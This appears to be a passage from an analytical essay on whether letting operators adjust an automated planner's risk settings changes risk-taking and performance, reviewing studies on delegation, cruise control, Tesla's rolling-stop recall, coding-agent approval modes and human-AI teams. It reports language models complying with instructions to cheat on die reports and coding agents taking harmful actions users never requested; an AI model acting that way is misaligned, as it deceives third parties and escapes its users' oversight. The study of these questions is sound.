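One study of cooperation does include a real gamble. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, everyone paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reached 120 units, they kept what they had left; otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it. The group would reach the target if everyone paid 2 units every round, but each player was better off if others paid more.

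Some groups played for themselves. In others, each person picked one of five simple computer agents to play the whole game for them. For example, one agent always paid 2 units, and another paid only if the rest of the group had been generous in the previous round. In a third set of groups, people built their own agent, which is quite close to configuring a planner. They chose its first payment, a threshold for the others' contributions, and what to pay when those contributions were above, at or below the threshold.

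| Who made the payments | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People themselves | 8 of 12 |
| An agent each person picked | 13 of 15 |
| An agent each person configured | 7 of 8 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitment devices. People who play for themselves often start out generous and then hold back because they feel betrayed or want to see what others do, while an agent keeps to its instructions. The explanation is plausible, but there were very few groups. Across both kinds of agent, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, and chance alone would produce at least as large a difference from the human groups about one time in five.

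If the effect is real, people who set a policy in advance exposed their group to less risk than people who acted in the moment. Being able to configure an agent made no visible difference to success, but people who had configured their own were more willing to use one again. Still, most participants in both sets of groups said they would rather play for themselves next time.

### A dial between accuracy and profit

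A setting can also make it easier for people to do something they would be ashamed to do directly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. For each roll, people earned the number they reported in cents, so they could earn more by lying.

In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 5". Some chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from. The others turned a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people chose whether to use the machine, and the results among those who did were almost the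 same.

| How people reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to how openly people have to ask for a lie under each method. Someone who writes the rule has to spell out the false report, while someone who turns the dial towards profit only states a goal and can leave the machine to work out how to reach it.

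The 15% counted as honest includes only people who set the dial fully to accuracy. Someone who set it at random would do that one time in seven, or 14%, which is close to the study's figure. Anyone who set it a single notch away counted as cheating, though they may not have thought of it as lying. The finding held when Köbis and colleagues used a measure based on the numbers reported, and when they changed the labels on the dial. So the dial does seem to have encouraged cheating, but the gap between 75% and 15% may exaggerate how much.

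L is a dial of this kind. An operator who wants to finish early can turn it down to 100 without saying that a 12% chance of losing the drone is acceptable. If people would object to that statement, the operator may be more willing to turn the dial than to choose route C by name. Control could then increase risk without any illusion, since the operator may know the odds. This applies mainly when somebody else bears the loss, because people who risk only their own property have nobody to deceive. A screen that made the operator confirm "35 minutes, 12% chance of losing the drone" would work more like the written rule.

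An ordinary route planner also can't refuse an instruction unless someone has given it a limit. When Köbis and colleagues had people carry out written instructions, about half of those asked to cheat to the full extent refused, even though refusing lost them money. Language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overwhelmingly complied, though these models are well behind current ones. A strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating worked best with the models, but it didn't always stop them. For the drone, a cap on the chance of loss would serve the same purpose, and the planner couldn't exceed it.

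The results on cooperation and cheating seem to conflict, since advance instructions made people less selfish in one case and more dishonest in the other. One explanation is that planning ahead weakens whatever people would feel in the moment. This helps when the feeling is a temptation, as it is for the driver in a hot car, but does harm when it is discomfort about lying, as it is for the person reporting a die roll. An operator with a late parcel and an impatient clinic on the phone is also tempted, and will probably choose better in advance. But an operator who would be alarmed to see the drone heading into the gap doesn't feel that alarm when setting L on a calm morning. No experiment has tested this explanation with a planner.

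### Believing in help that isn't there

People may also take more risk because they think a machine has made them better at a task. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) told participants that a headset would read their brain activity and that an AI would use the readings to play inaudible sounds to sharpen their minds. The headset recorded brain activity but played nothing. The final analysis included 27 participants, who each did a card task once with the system supposedly on and once with it off.

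In each round, 27 cards briefly lay face up and then moved around too fast to follow. Most cards were worth 10 or 30 points, but either one or three deducted 250 or 750. Participants chose how many cards to turn over, and turning over more meant more risk. On average, they expected to score 480 points with the system on and 347 with it off.

*Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, a press release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that belief in the system made people take greater risks. But the paper itself found no direct effect of telling people that the system was on. Participants turned over about 0.8 more cards per round in that condition, with a 95% interval from 0.4 fewer to 2 more. People who expected a larger benefit from the system did take more risk when they thought it was on. Those expectations were not randomly assigned, so a third factor,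 such as enthusiasm for new technology, could explain both the expectations and the risk-taking.

Villa and colleagues treat the direct effect as negligible because the interval in their paper stays close to 1 card or less. But they coded the two conditions as 1 and −1, so the difference between the conditions is twice the reported figure. With 27 people, the study can't rule out a difference of 2 cards, which would be worth knowing about when the average is between 18 and 19.

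In this task, unlike the balloon task, extra risk was excessive by the odds on the screen. Suppose three cards each lose the player 250 points and the other 24 each gain 30. The first card then has an average value of (24 × 30 − 3 × 250)/27, or −1.1 points, so a player who can't tell the cards apart shouldn't turn over any. In seven of the eight combinations in the study, the best number of cards to turn over is zero or one. In the eighth, with a single loss card of 250 points and gains of 30, the best number is 18. In rounds that the researchers hadn't rigged to end in a loss, participants turned over an average of 14.5 cards when there were three loss cards and 22.6 when there was one.

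The participants had some reason for this, because they had just seen the cards face up and may have thought they could follow them. The game also encouraged them, because the researchers had arranged for the loss cards to come last in 13 of the 20 rounds in each condition, so turning over one more card nearly always brought a gain. The participants' brains also responded less strongly to loss cards when they thought the system was on. Villa and colleagues interpret this to mean that people took those losses less personally.

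This experiment varied what people believed about a machine but gave them no control over it. It is still relevant to a planner's settings, because an operator's choice of L depends on what they think the software can do. If a supplier advertises a new version with "AI hazard avoidance" that doesn't make the drone any safer, an operator who expects a lot from it may still lower L. The owners could guard against this by telling operators how many drones the new version has lost, and by keeping the old limits on L until there have been enough flights to tell whether it is safer.

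## Which settings people choose in cars and AI agents

Most of these experiments were short and had low stakes. Drivers and programmers choose settings for machines they use every day, and records of those choices can show whether people move away from a cautious default. The records are less useful for learning whether a bold setting makes people bolder, because bolder people may be more likely to choose it.

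### How closely drivers follow

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed but slows it down behind slower traffic. The driver chooses a time gap, which is how many seconds the car stays behind the one ahead. At 65 miles an hour, a one-second gap is about 95 feet and a 0.6-second gap about 57 feet, according to *Preferred Following Distance and Performance in an Emergency Event*. A shorter gap leaves less time to react but also less room for other cars to cut in.

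For *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues (2011) lent cars to eight men and eight women who commuted in the San Francisco Bay Area. For about a week and a half, the drivers used ordinary adaptive cruise control, which offered following gaps of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds. They then made three to five commutes with a cooperative system, which can follow more closely because it receives data from the car ahead by radio. It offered gaps of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds.

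Both systems started at the longest gap whenever a driver switched them on, but most drivers soon shortened it. Drivers used the ordinary system's shortest gap about half the time and its longest gap 31% of the time. With the cooperative system, they chose 0.6 seconds for 57% of their time following another car and 0.7 seconds for another 24%.

These choices were riskier than the default, but with the ordinary system they were not much riskier than the drivers' own habits. The average setting was 1.54 seconds, and the average gap in manual driving was 1.64 seconds.

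Nowakowski and colleagues list the gap each driver used most often when driving by hand and when using the ordinary system, so readers can check whether drivers who kept shorter gaps by hand also chose shorter gap settings.

| Usual gap when driving by hand | Drivers | Mostly set 1.1 s | Mostly set 1.6 s | Mostly set 2.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s or less | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.6 s or more | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

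Six of the seven drivers who followed closely when driving manually also preferred the system's shortest gap, compared with three of the other nine. If habits and settings were unrelated, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence for a link is suggestive but not conclusive.

Drivers may also have grown bolder as they used the system. On their first commute with the ordinary system, they kept the longest gap 52% of the time, but by the third commute they used the shortest gap most. One woman kept a 2.2-second gap for eight commutes, then moved down to 1.1 seconds over the last four. These changes could also reflect justified trust in a system that had worked well, and the researchers had encouraged everyone to try all the gaps.

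A change in how people drove with the system off would be a better sign of growing boldness. After using the system, the men left an average gap about 0.2 seconds shorter when driving by hand, once the researchers adjusted for missing trips, while the women's gap hardly changed. There were too few drivers and trips for either result to mean much.

The cooperative system produced the largest shift. Its longest gap was 1.1 seconds, so nine drivers had to follow more closely than they usually did by hand. The other seven usually kept a gap of 1.1 seconds or less and could have chosen roughly the same gap on the system, but five chose a shorter one and two kept the same. A shorter gap isn't necessarily more dangerous with this system, because the radio link lets the car react sooner. A researcher sat in the car during these trips, and the system worked only behind a second test car, which gave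 drivers a reason to stop others from cutting in.

The test covered 235 commutes with the two systems, far too few to show whether shorter gaps cause more crashes. The FHWA, the US highway agency, studied emergencies in a driving simulator and considered drivers' preferred gaps separately from the gap the system kept. Drivers' preferences had no significant effect on whether they avoided a collision. Drivers who were following closely tended to intervene faster, as partial risk compensation would predict. The FHWA concluded that performance depends more on the system's gap than on the driver's preference.

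The default gap had little lasting influence on the drivers in California, but the gap reset to the default each time they switched the system on. A similar reset at the start of each shift would keep the drone's L from staying at 700 after a tissue sample.

### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software steers, brakes and changes lanes while a driver supervises. A test version offered three profiles called "Chill", "Average" and "Assertive". CarExpert's *US authority issues recall for Tesla's rolling stop feature* says that in Assertive the car follows more closely and changes lanes more often. Some drivers could also let the car roll slowly through stop signs.

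In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to remove the rolling-stop function. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the function let a car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour. It had to be on in the profile settings, and every road at the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. Visibility also had to be good enough, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

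Tesla had limited the setting quite carefully, but the car could still break traffic law. After two meetings with NHTSA, the company disabled the function for everyone through a software update. For the drone, this would be like a regulator banning route C no matter how low the operator sets L.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to rolling stops in the 15 months the function had existed. This is weak evidence of safety, because the filing doesn't include how many drivers had turned the function on or how many stop signs they had rolled through. Without those numbers, it is also impossible to tell what share of drivers chose the riskier option.

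News reports disagree about which profiles allowed rolling stops. Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system* reports that drivers had to select Assertive, while The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs* reports that Average allowed them too. If Average was enough, drivers who wanted nothing unusual may have got rolling stops. Even someone who picked Assertive may only have wanted more lane changes. When a profile bundles several behaviours, a user's choice of it reveals little about how much risk they want from each one.

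Later investigations don't settle whether bolder profiles cause harm. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Xinhua, 2026, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*). These figures cover the whole system and aren't broken down by profile. By October 2026, the agency was also reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). If that claim is correct, the company rather than a private driver is responsible for the overly bold setting.

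### Approval settings in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked by default for approval before each command or edit. Users could allow some kinds of command in advance or turn off all approval requests. This is a choice about autonomy, more like letting the drone take off without asking than like changing L.

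In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people come to trust the agent, and that some are simply adjusting the product to their taste.

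Experienced users may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. The increase in interruptions doesn't show that they oversee the agent more closely overall, because users who approve every action can reject a bad command before it runs and have less need to interrupt.

Automatic approval could also increase without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose half of new users use it in 40% of their sessions and the other half never do, for an average of 20%. If the cautious half leave, the average among those who remain is 40%. This is a realistic worry because, as Anthropic notes, the approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, when the study came out, a person had to average about five a day.

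An independent study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. That share was stable over the months of the study, and it was similar whether the agent wrote nearly all of the final code or none of it. These results differ from Anthropic's but don't directly conflict with them, since *SWE-chat* compared months and ways of working, while Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience.

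Baumann and colleagues also found that code written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for code that people and the agent wrote together and 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. Part of this gap may arise because people checked the agent's code less. But people who let the agent write everything may also know less about security or care less about the project, in which case their code would have been weaker anyway.

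### How much protection approval gives

Turning off approval requests adds little risk if people approve almost everything anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. The 97% is hard to interpret by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were harmless.

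In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one approval request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of testers refused it, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Still, a programmer who refuses only 5% of dangerous commands loses very little protection by turning the requests off.

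Auto mode allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Users have less say over each action, but on this evidence they are safer. Whether a setting that gives the machine more freedom is riskier therefore depends on how well the person was doing the job that the machine takes over.

Anthropic's data from real use are less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users had mostly picked their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in their work. The percentages also leave out sessions that weren't flagged. If the safety systems flagged manual sessions less than 38% as often as auto mode sessions, serious harm would have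 been rarer under manual approval.

Letting people write their own rules may protect them less than automated review or asking them to approve each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared these three methods, with the rules written in advance in plain language. The participants had no professional software background and supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond what its user had asked. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people took part, and the participants' own rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Participants didn't choose their method, so the result doesn't just reflect who prefers to write rules. It counts against giving operators control, although writing rules for many kinds of action is harder than choosing one value of L.

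### Bold people or bold settings

Some people seem to be consistently bolder than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 programmers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between programmers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Together, these left most of the variation unexplained. Programmers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without looking closely, and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

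This fits the idea that bold people choose bold settings. But a programmer who has worked for months with few interruptions may have lost the habit of checking, and such a programmer would give the same answers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny also varies with time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn that someone who keeps approving requests may be tired rather than expressing a preference.

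Another result from the survey shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Of the programmers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more without checking. However, adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents reduced the odds ratio only from 3.02 to 2.76. Either hearing about incidents makes people careless, which would be odd, or the groups differ in some way that the survey didn't measure. Usage records have the same weakness.

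The two explanations lead to different decisions for the drone's owners. Under either one, a limit on the dial will stop bold operators from flying route C. If bold operators choose low values of L, the limit will leave them just as willing to take risks elsewhere, but if a low L makes operators bold, the limit will also make them more careful about everything else.

### What a randomised default would show

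Suppose the owners find that operators who keep L at 100 skip the weather check before 30% of flights, while operators who keep it at 400 skip it before 10%. Careless people may prefer 100, or operators may get used to risk at 100 and stop checking. Both explanations fit the figures, and more records of the same kind won't show which is right. Following each operator over time isn't enough either, because a new bonus for speed could lead someone to both lower L and skip more checks in the same month.

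The owners could find out by randomly giving half of their new operators a default L of 100 and the other half a default of 400, then letting everyone change it. A month later, perhaps 70% of the first group would be at 100, compared with 20% of the second.

| | Started at 100 | Started at 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Now using 100 | 70% | 20% |
| Checks skipped, if the setting causes it | 24% | 14% |
| Checks skipped, if only the person matters | the same in both groups | the same in both groups |

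If skipping checks depends only on the operator, both groups skip equally many, because random assignment spreads careless operators evenly between them. The groups differ by 10 percentage points if the setting is the only cause. Half of the operators keep whichever value they started with, so the effect on them is 10 divided by 0.5, or 20 points. The test can't measure the effect on the 20% who would choose 100 regardless of their starting value.

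The owners have to compare everyone who started at 100 with everyone who started at 400, including those who changed the setting. If they compared only the operators who kept their default, they would again be comparing people who had chosen differently.

The test can still go wrong because operators who start at 100 may take that default as the owners' advice that the risk is low, and skip checks for that reason even after raising L. It can also go wrong if operators change the default too soon for it to affect their behaviour. Most of the drivers in California switched away from the longest gap within a few commutes, so the researchers would probably have learned little about later behaviour by randomising the starting gap.

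Anthropic's change of default in August switched many users at once, but not at random. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, and they probably care more about settings than the users who were switched. Comparing the same users before and after the change avoids that problem, but a new model or a harder project in the same weeks could also explain a difference in their behavior. If Anthropic randomly assigned new users one of the two defaults, it could measure whether auto mode makes people check plans and finished code less carefully.

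## Whether operator and planner together perform better

The drone's owners care about joint performance, so even if a randomised default showed that a low L makes operators careless, they would have to weigh that harm against whatever operators contribute by changing the setting. Two experiments with simulated military missions compared planners whose objective function people could change with planners whose objective function they couldn't.

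### Six people planning in advance

In the older experiment, which Clare describes, Forest and colleagues (2007) had six people schedule several drones against targets of known value and danger. Some interfaces had sliders to weight five factors: the total value of the targets, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged people to maximise target value and minimise time. The best plans by those two measures came from an interface without adjustable weights. Yet people rated the interface that gave them the most control over the weights highest, and trusted its plans more.

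The score left out risk, and participants said afterwards that they had applied their own risk tolerances, so this result may not show that control makes plans worse. Anyone who gives weight to something the score ignores will lose points. If the parcel drone's owners scored it on delivery time alone, a planner built for that score would fly route C in 35 minutes, and an operator who cared about the drone would fly route B in 45. The operator would score 10 minutes worse, although route B is better by the equivalent of 22 minutes if the true L is 400.

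The researchers could not judge the participants' plans fairly without knowing how much risk a commander would accept. The study also had only six participants, too few to support firm conclusions, and they had up to 15 minutes to plan, which an operator in the middle of a mission doesn't have.

In the MIT thesis *Trust-Based Design of Human-Guided Algorithms*, Thomer (2007) had people route military aircraft to enemy targets with a planner they could steer towards their own objectives. Thomer had designed the planner's controls and displays to help people judge how far to trust it. The design significantly affected trust and the planner's performance, but affected the quality of the final plans only in some cases. Because the design included both controls and displays, the result doesn't isolate the effect of control. Thomer concluded that people needed more information about the planner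 to calibrate their trust.

Clare summarises a related study by Bruni and Cummings, in which people matched cruise missiles with targets. One interface let them choose and rank the criteria that a search algorithm used, and then correct its solution by hand. They performed no better with this interface than with a more manual method, but they needed significantly fewer steps.

### Thirty people replanning under time pressure

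Clare and colleagues ran the larger experiment on their simulator with four unmanned vehicles. The simulator's five goals conflict with one another. Area coverage sends the vehicles to unexplored ground, even if the operator has asked for a search elsewhere, while the search goal makes them follow those requests. Target tracking keeps them on targets already found. Hostile destruction lets the armed vehicle attack, and fuel efficiency slows the vehicles down so that they refuel less often.

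A selected goal has a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one has a weight of 0.05 (0 for hostile destruction). If the operator selects only area coverage, that goal accounts for 87% of the total weight (1.0 out of 1.15). If the operator selects all five goals, each accounts for 20%.

The 30 participants were students and researchers, and only one had military experience. Ten used a planner with a fixed objective function, ten could select one goal at a time, and ten could select any combination. Each person supervised two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets. In one, the orders throughout were to track every target and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, the orders changed every five minutes. They were first to cover as much ground as possible, then to search two particular quadrants, then to track targets closely, and finally to destroy all hostile targets. Attacks were forbidden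 for the first ten minutes.

| | Fixed goals | One goal at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched, steady orders | 60.6% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| Area searched, changing orders | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Targets found, steady orders | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| Targets found, changing orders | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Time targets tracked, steady orders | 89.5% | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Time targets tracked, changing orders | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
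| Self-rated performance (1 to 5), steady orders | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Self-rated performance (1 to 5), changing orders | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but that isn't strong evidence that settings make no difference. An effect would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations for a comparison of two groups of ten to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the area searched in one mission, that is roughly 14 percentage points. The free-combination group searched slightly more ground than the fixed group in both missions and tracked targets for slightly longer, so a modest benefit is possible.

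The largest gap is in the targets found under steady orders, 72% for the fixed group against 87% and 84% for the others. This difference would be statistically significant if tested alone, but it is the most striking of many comparisons. If settings help operators pass on new priorities, they should help most when the orders change, yet in that mission all three groups found about 90% of the targets. Clare and colleagues suggest that the changing orders may themselves have helped by reminding people of their goals, although the targets were also in different places in the two missions.

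A more basic problem is that the fixed planner didn't use the same five goals as the adjustable planners. Its formula rewarded assigning many high-priority tasks and limited delays when vehicles switched between tasks. The designers chose the five goals to match the measures they would use to judge the operators. So even if the adjustable planners had clearly performed better, the reason could have been their better formula rather than how the operators used it.

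### Awareness, broken rules and confidence

Operators who could combine goals freely seemed more aware of what was going on. They answered 38 of 40 chat-window questions correctly, compared with 32 for the one-goal group and 30 for the fixed group. These scores assume two questions per person in each mission, which fits the averages and spreads in Clare's thesis. This group was also better at relabelling unknown targets as friendly or hostile when intelligence arrived, with 65% accuracy under steady orders and 90% under changing orders, compared with 40% and 47% for the fixed group.

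An interface fault may account for some of this. While the orders forbade attacks, the fixed planner kept proposing them, and the button for refusing also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten people in the fixed group pressed it at least once, while the other two groups pressed it only once between them. The fixed group therefore had extra interruptions and relabelling to deal with. That might also be why they took 22 seconds to answer a question asked about four minutes into the mission, when the other groups took 9. But the fault can't explain the gap under steady orders, which allowed attacks from the start.

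The one-goal group found 7.0 of the ten targets in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, compared with 5.8 for the fixed group and 5.9 for the free-combination group. A planner that puts nearly all its weight on covering ground should find targets quickly, but the one-goal group's lead had disappeared by the end of the mission.

The one-goal group also had to change the objective function more often, averaging 28.3 changes per mission compared with 12.4 for people who could combine goals. The only three people who destroyed a target while the orders forbade it were all in the one-goal group. If the interface had no effect on these violations, all three would fall in that group about 3% of the time. Clare and colleagues think the frequent changes gave people more chances to make a mistake.

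Selecting the wrong goal did not by itself break the rule, though, because the operator also had to approve each launch. The fixed group repeatedly received forbidden launch requests and refused them all. Perhaps someone who has just selected hostile destruction sees the launch request as the next step in their own plan, while someone who never asked for an attack considers the request more carefully. Three cases are too few to establish this, but it would matter to owners who rely on approval to catch bad settings, since an operator who has lowered L to get route C may approve route C without checking it.

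Clare ran about 36 statistical tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be an 84% chance of at least one false positive. After a correction for this, the groups differed significantly only in how often they changed the goals and in how they rated their performance and confidence, both of which the free-combination group rated higher than the fixed group did. The results on awareness and early targets were no longer significant. Clare's tests of awareness and self-ratings also treated each person's two missions as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. However, the difference in self-rated performance is large enough to be convincing even in the mission with steady orders alone.

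Operators with the most flexible settings thought they had done better, but the mission results don't confirm it. They also weren't significantly more satisfied with the planner's plans, and one complained of having to trick the planner into doing things. An owner who asked these operators whether the settings had helped would probably get a more favourable answer than the results justify.

Neither experiment tested whether control leads people to accept too much risk. The simulator's five goals did not include vehicle safety, and the risk-slider task had no agreed correct level of risk. The evidence on trust comes from ratings, not from how people responded to good and bad plans.

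Clare and colleagues also leave open whether people can outperform well-chosen fixed weights. Researchers could test this by giving one group the same five goals with weights that switch automatically when the orders change. That would be easy in this task, because the operators learned their new priorities from a text message that could also have been sent to the planner.

### Compared with the better of the two

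An operator working with a planner may perform better than the operator alone but worse than the planner alone. Cummings, How and colleagues report that people who guided planners in a similar search-and-track mission improved performance by up to 50%. In other kinds of tasks, the results of adding a person to a machine have been less encouraging.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations performed better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

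| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 (not significant) |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the second and third rows with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. An AI system that spotted fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time and people were right 55% of the time, but people who saw the AI's answers were right only 69% of the time. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people scored 81%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

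An operator improves on a planner's results only by fixing more bad plans than the number of good ones they spoil. In every 100 bird photographs, the AI got 27 wrong, so the people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors to reach 90%. In every 100 hotel reviews, they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If a planner produces 90 good plans and 10 bad ones, an operator who fixes half of the bad ones must spoil fewer than 5 of the good ones to improve the total. A better planner leaves fewer bad plans to fix, so the operator has less room for unnecessary changes.

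The same team has since automated the review, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the results (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The October 2026 run covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and the results vary too widely for either average to predict the outcome in a particular job.

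These averages do not apply directly to a planner's settings. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision, as an operator does when approving or overriding a route. When the operator controls the settings instead, the operator and the planner do different parts of the job. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance, and their average of +0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 run, combinations with some division of labour did significantly better than others, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these studies may differ in other ways.

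An operator who is worse than the planner at a task can still have useful information. The drone's operator would be much worse than the planner at finding routes, but may be the only one who knows that the box contains a tissue sample. The −0.54 figure is evidence against letting that operator redraw routes, but much weaker evidence against letting them report what is in the box.

People may also need feedback to learn when their changes help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures and finds tentative evidence that results were better in studies where participants were told how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback and with losses when they didn't.

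A drone's operator gets quick feedback about delivery times but very slow feedback about risk. Suppose the planner puts the risk on route B at 4% when it is really 8%. The chance of 25 safe flights in a row is 36% if the risk is 4% and 12% if it is 8%, so the operator would learn little from even a month of safe deliveries. Owners could speed up the feedback about risk by pooling records from many drones and including near misses.

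### Visible failures and expert operators

In one experiment, a person and a robot together clearly performed better than either alone. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had people guide a simulated robot through a maze and back. People used a joystick on one run, clicked on destinations for the robot to reach by itself on another, and could switch between the two whenever they liked on a third. To hinder each in turn, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings in one part of the maze, and in another they had the operator compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot waited or drove on.

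| | Joystick only | Robot drives itself | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time plus 10 seconds per collision | 453.9 | 490.0 | 419.2 |
| Workload score | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

The 23 participants with usable data did best when they could switch between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive, and the differences in the combined score were significant. They drove through the noisy area themselves and let the robot drive while they looked at the pictures. Switching took more effort than letting the robot drive throughout, but many participants liked it best.

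The conditions were close to ideal for the operator, because the two weaknesses never overlapped and everyone had practised with both until they could finish a training course in time without a collision. The drone's operator would rarely have such favourable conditions. If the planner's risk estimates are wrong, no visible noise on the screen reveals the error. Choosing who drives also differs from choosing a weight, since the operator can see within seconds whether taking over has helped.

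Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested less practised operators. Twenty-seven people watched recordings of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels. In each tunnel, they could intervene once by giving the robot a new point to head for. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot would cover with and without that help.

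The robot performed better with help from the five experts and the eleven people with intermediate experience than it did alone. Help from the eleven novices made no significant difference. They tended to step in early, when the robot might still have freed itself, and some of their interventions reduced the area it covered. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its only serious mistake there came late in the mission, when it went back into a tunnel it had already explored, and few people noticed.

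Confidence was a poor guide to who could help. On a scale from 1 to 10, average confidence was 7.0 among novices, 6.8 among experts and 4.2 among people with intermediate experience. Owners who gave control of the settings to whoever felt ready for it would choose novices ahead of people who had improved the results. The exact differences are uncertain, because only 19 of the 27 participants answered the confidence question and the analysis of area treated each person's four runs as independent. Jiang and colleagues also tested interventions in a single route, and an expert at rescuing a stuck robot may have no special skill at setting a planner's weights.

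### When control should help

These results are consistent with the idea that an operator's control over a setting improves joint performance if the gain from the operator knowing things the planner doesn't exceeds the loss from errors in the values the operator enters. Both the gain and the loss can be calculated for the drone.

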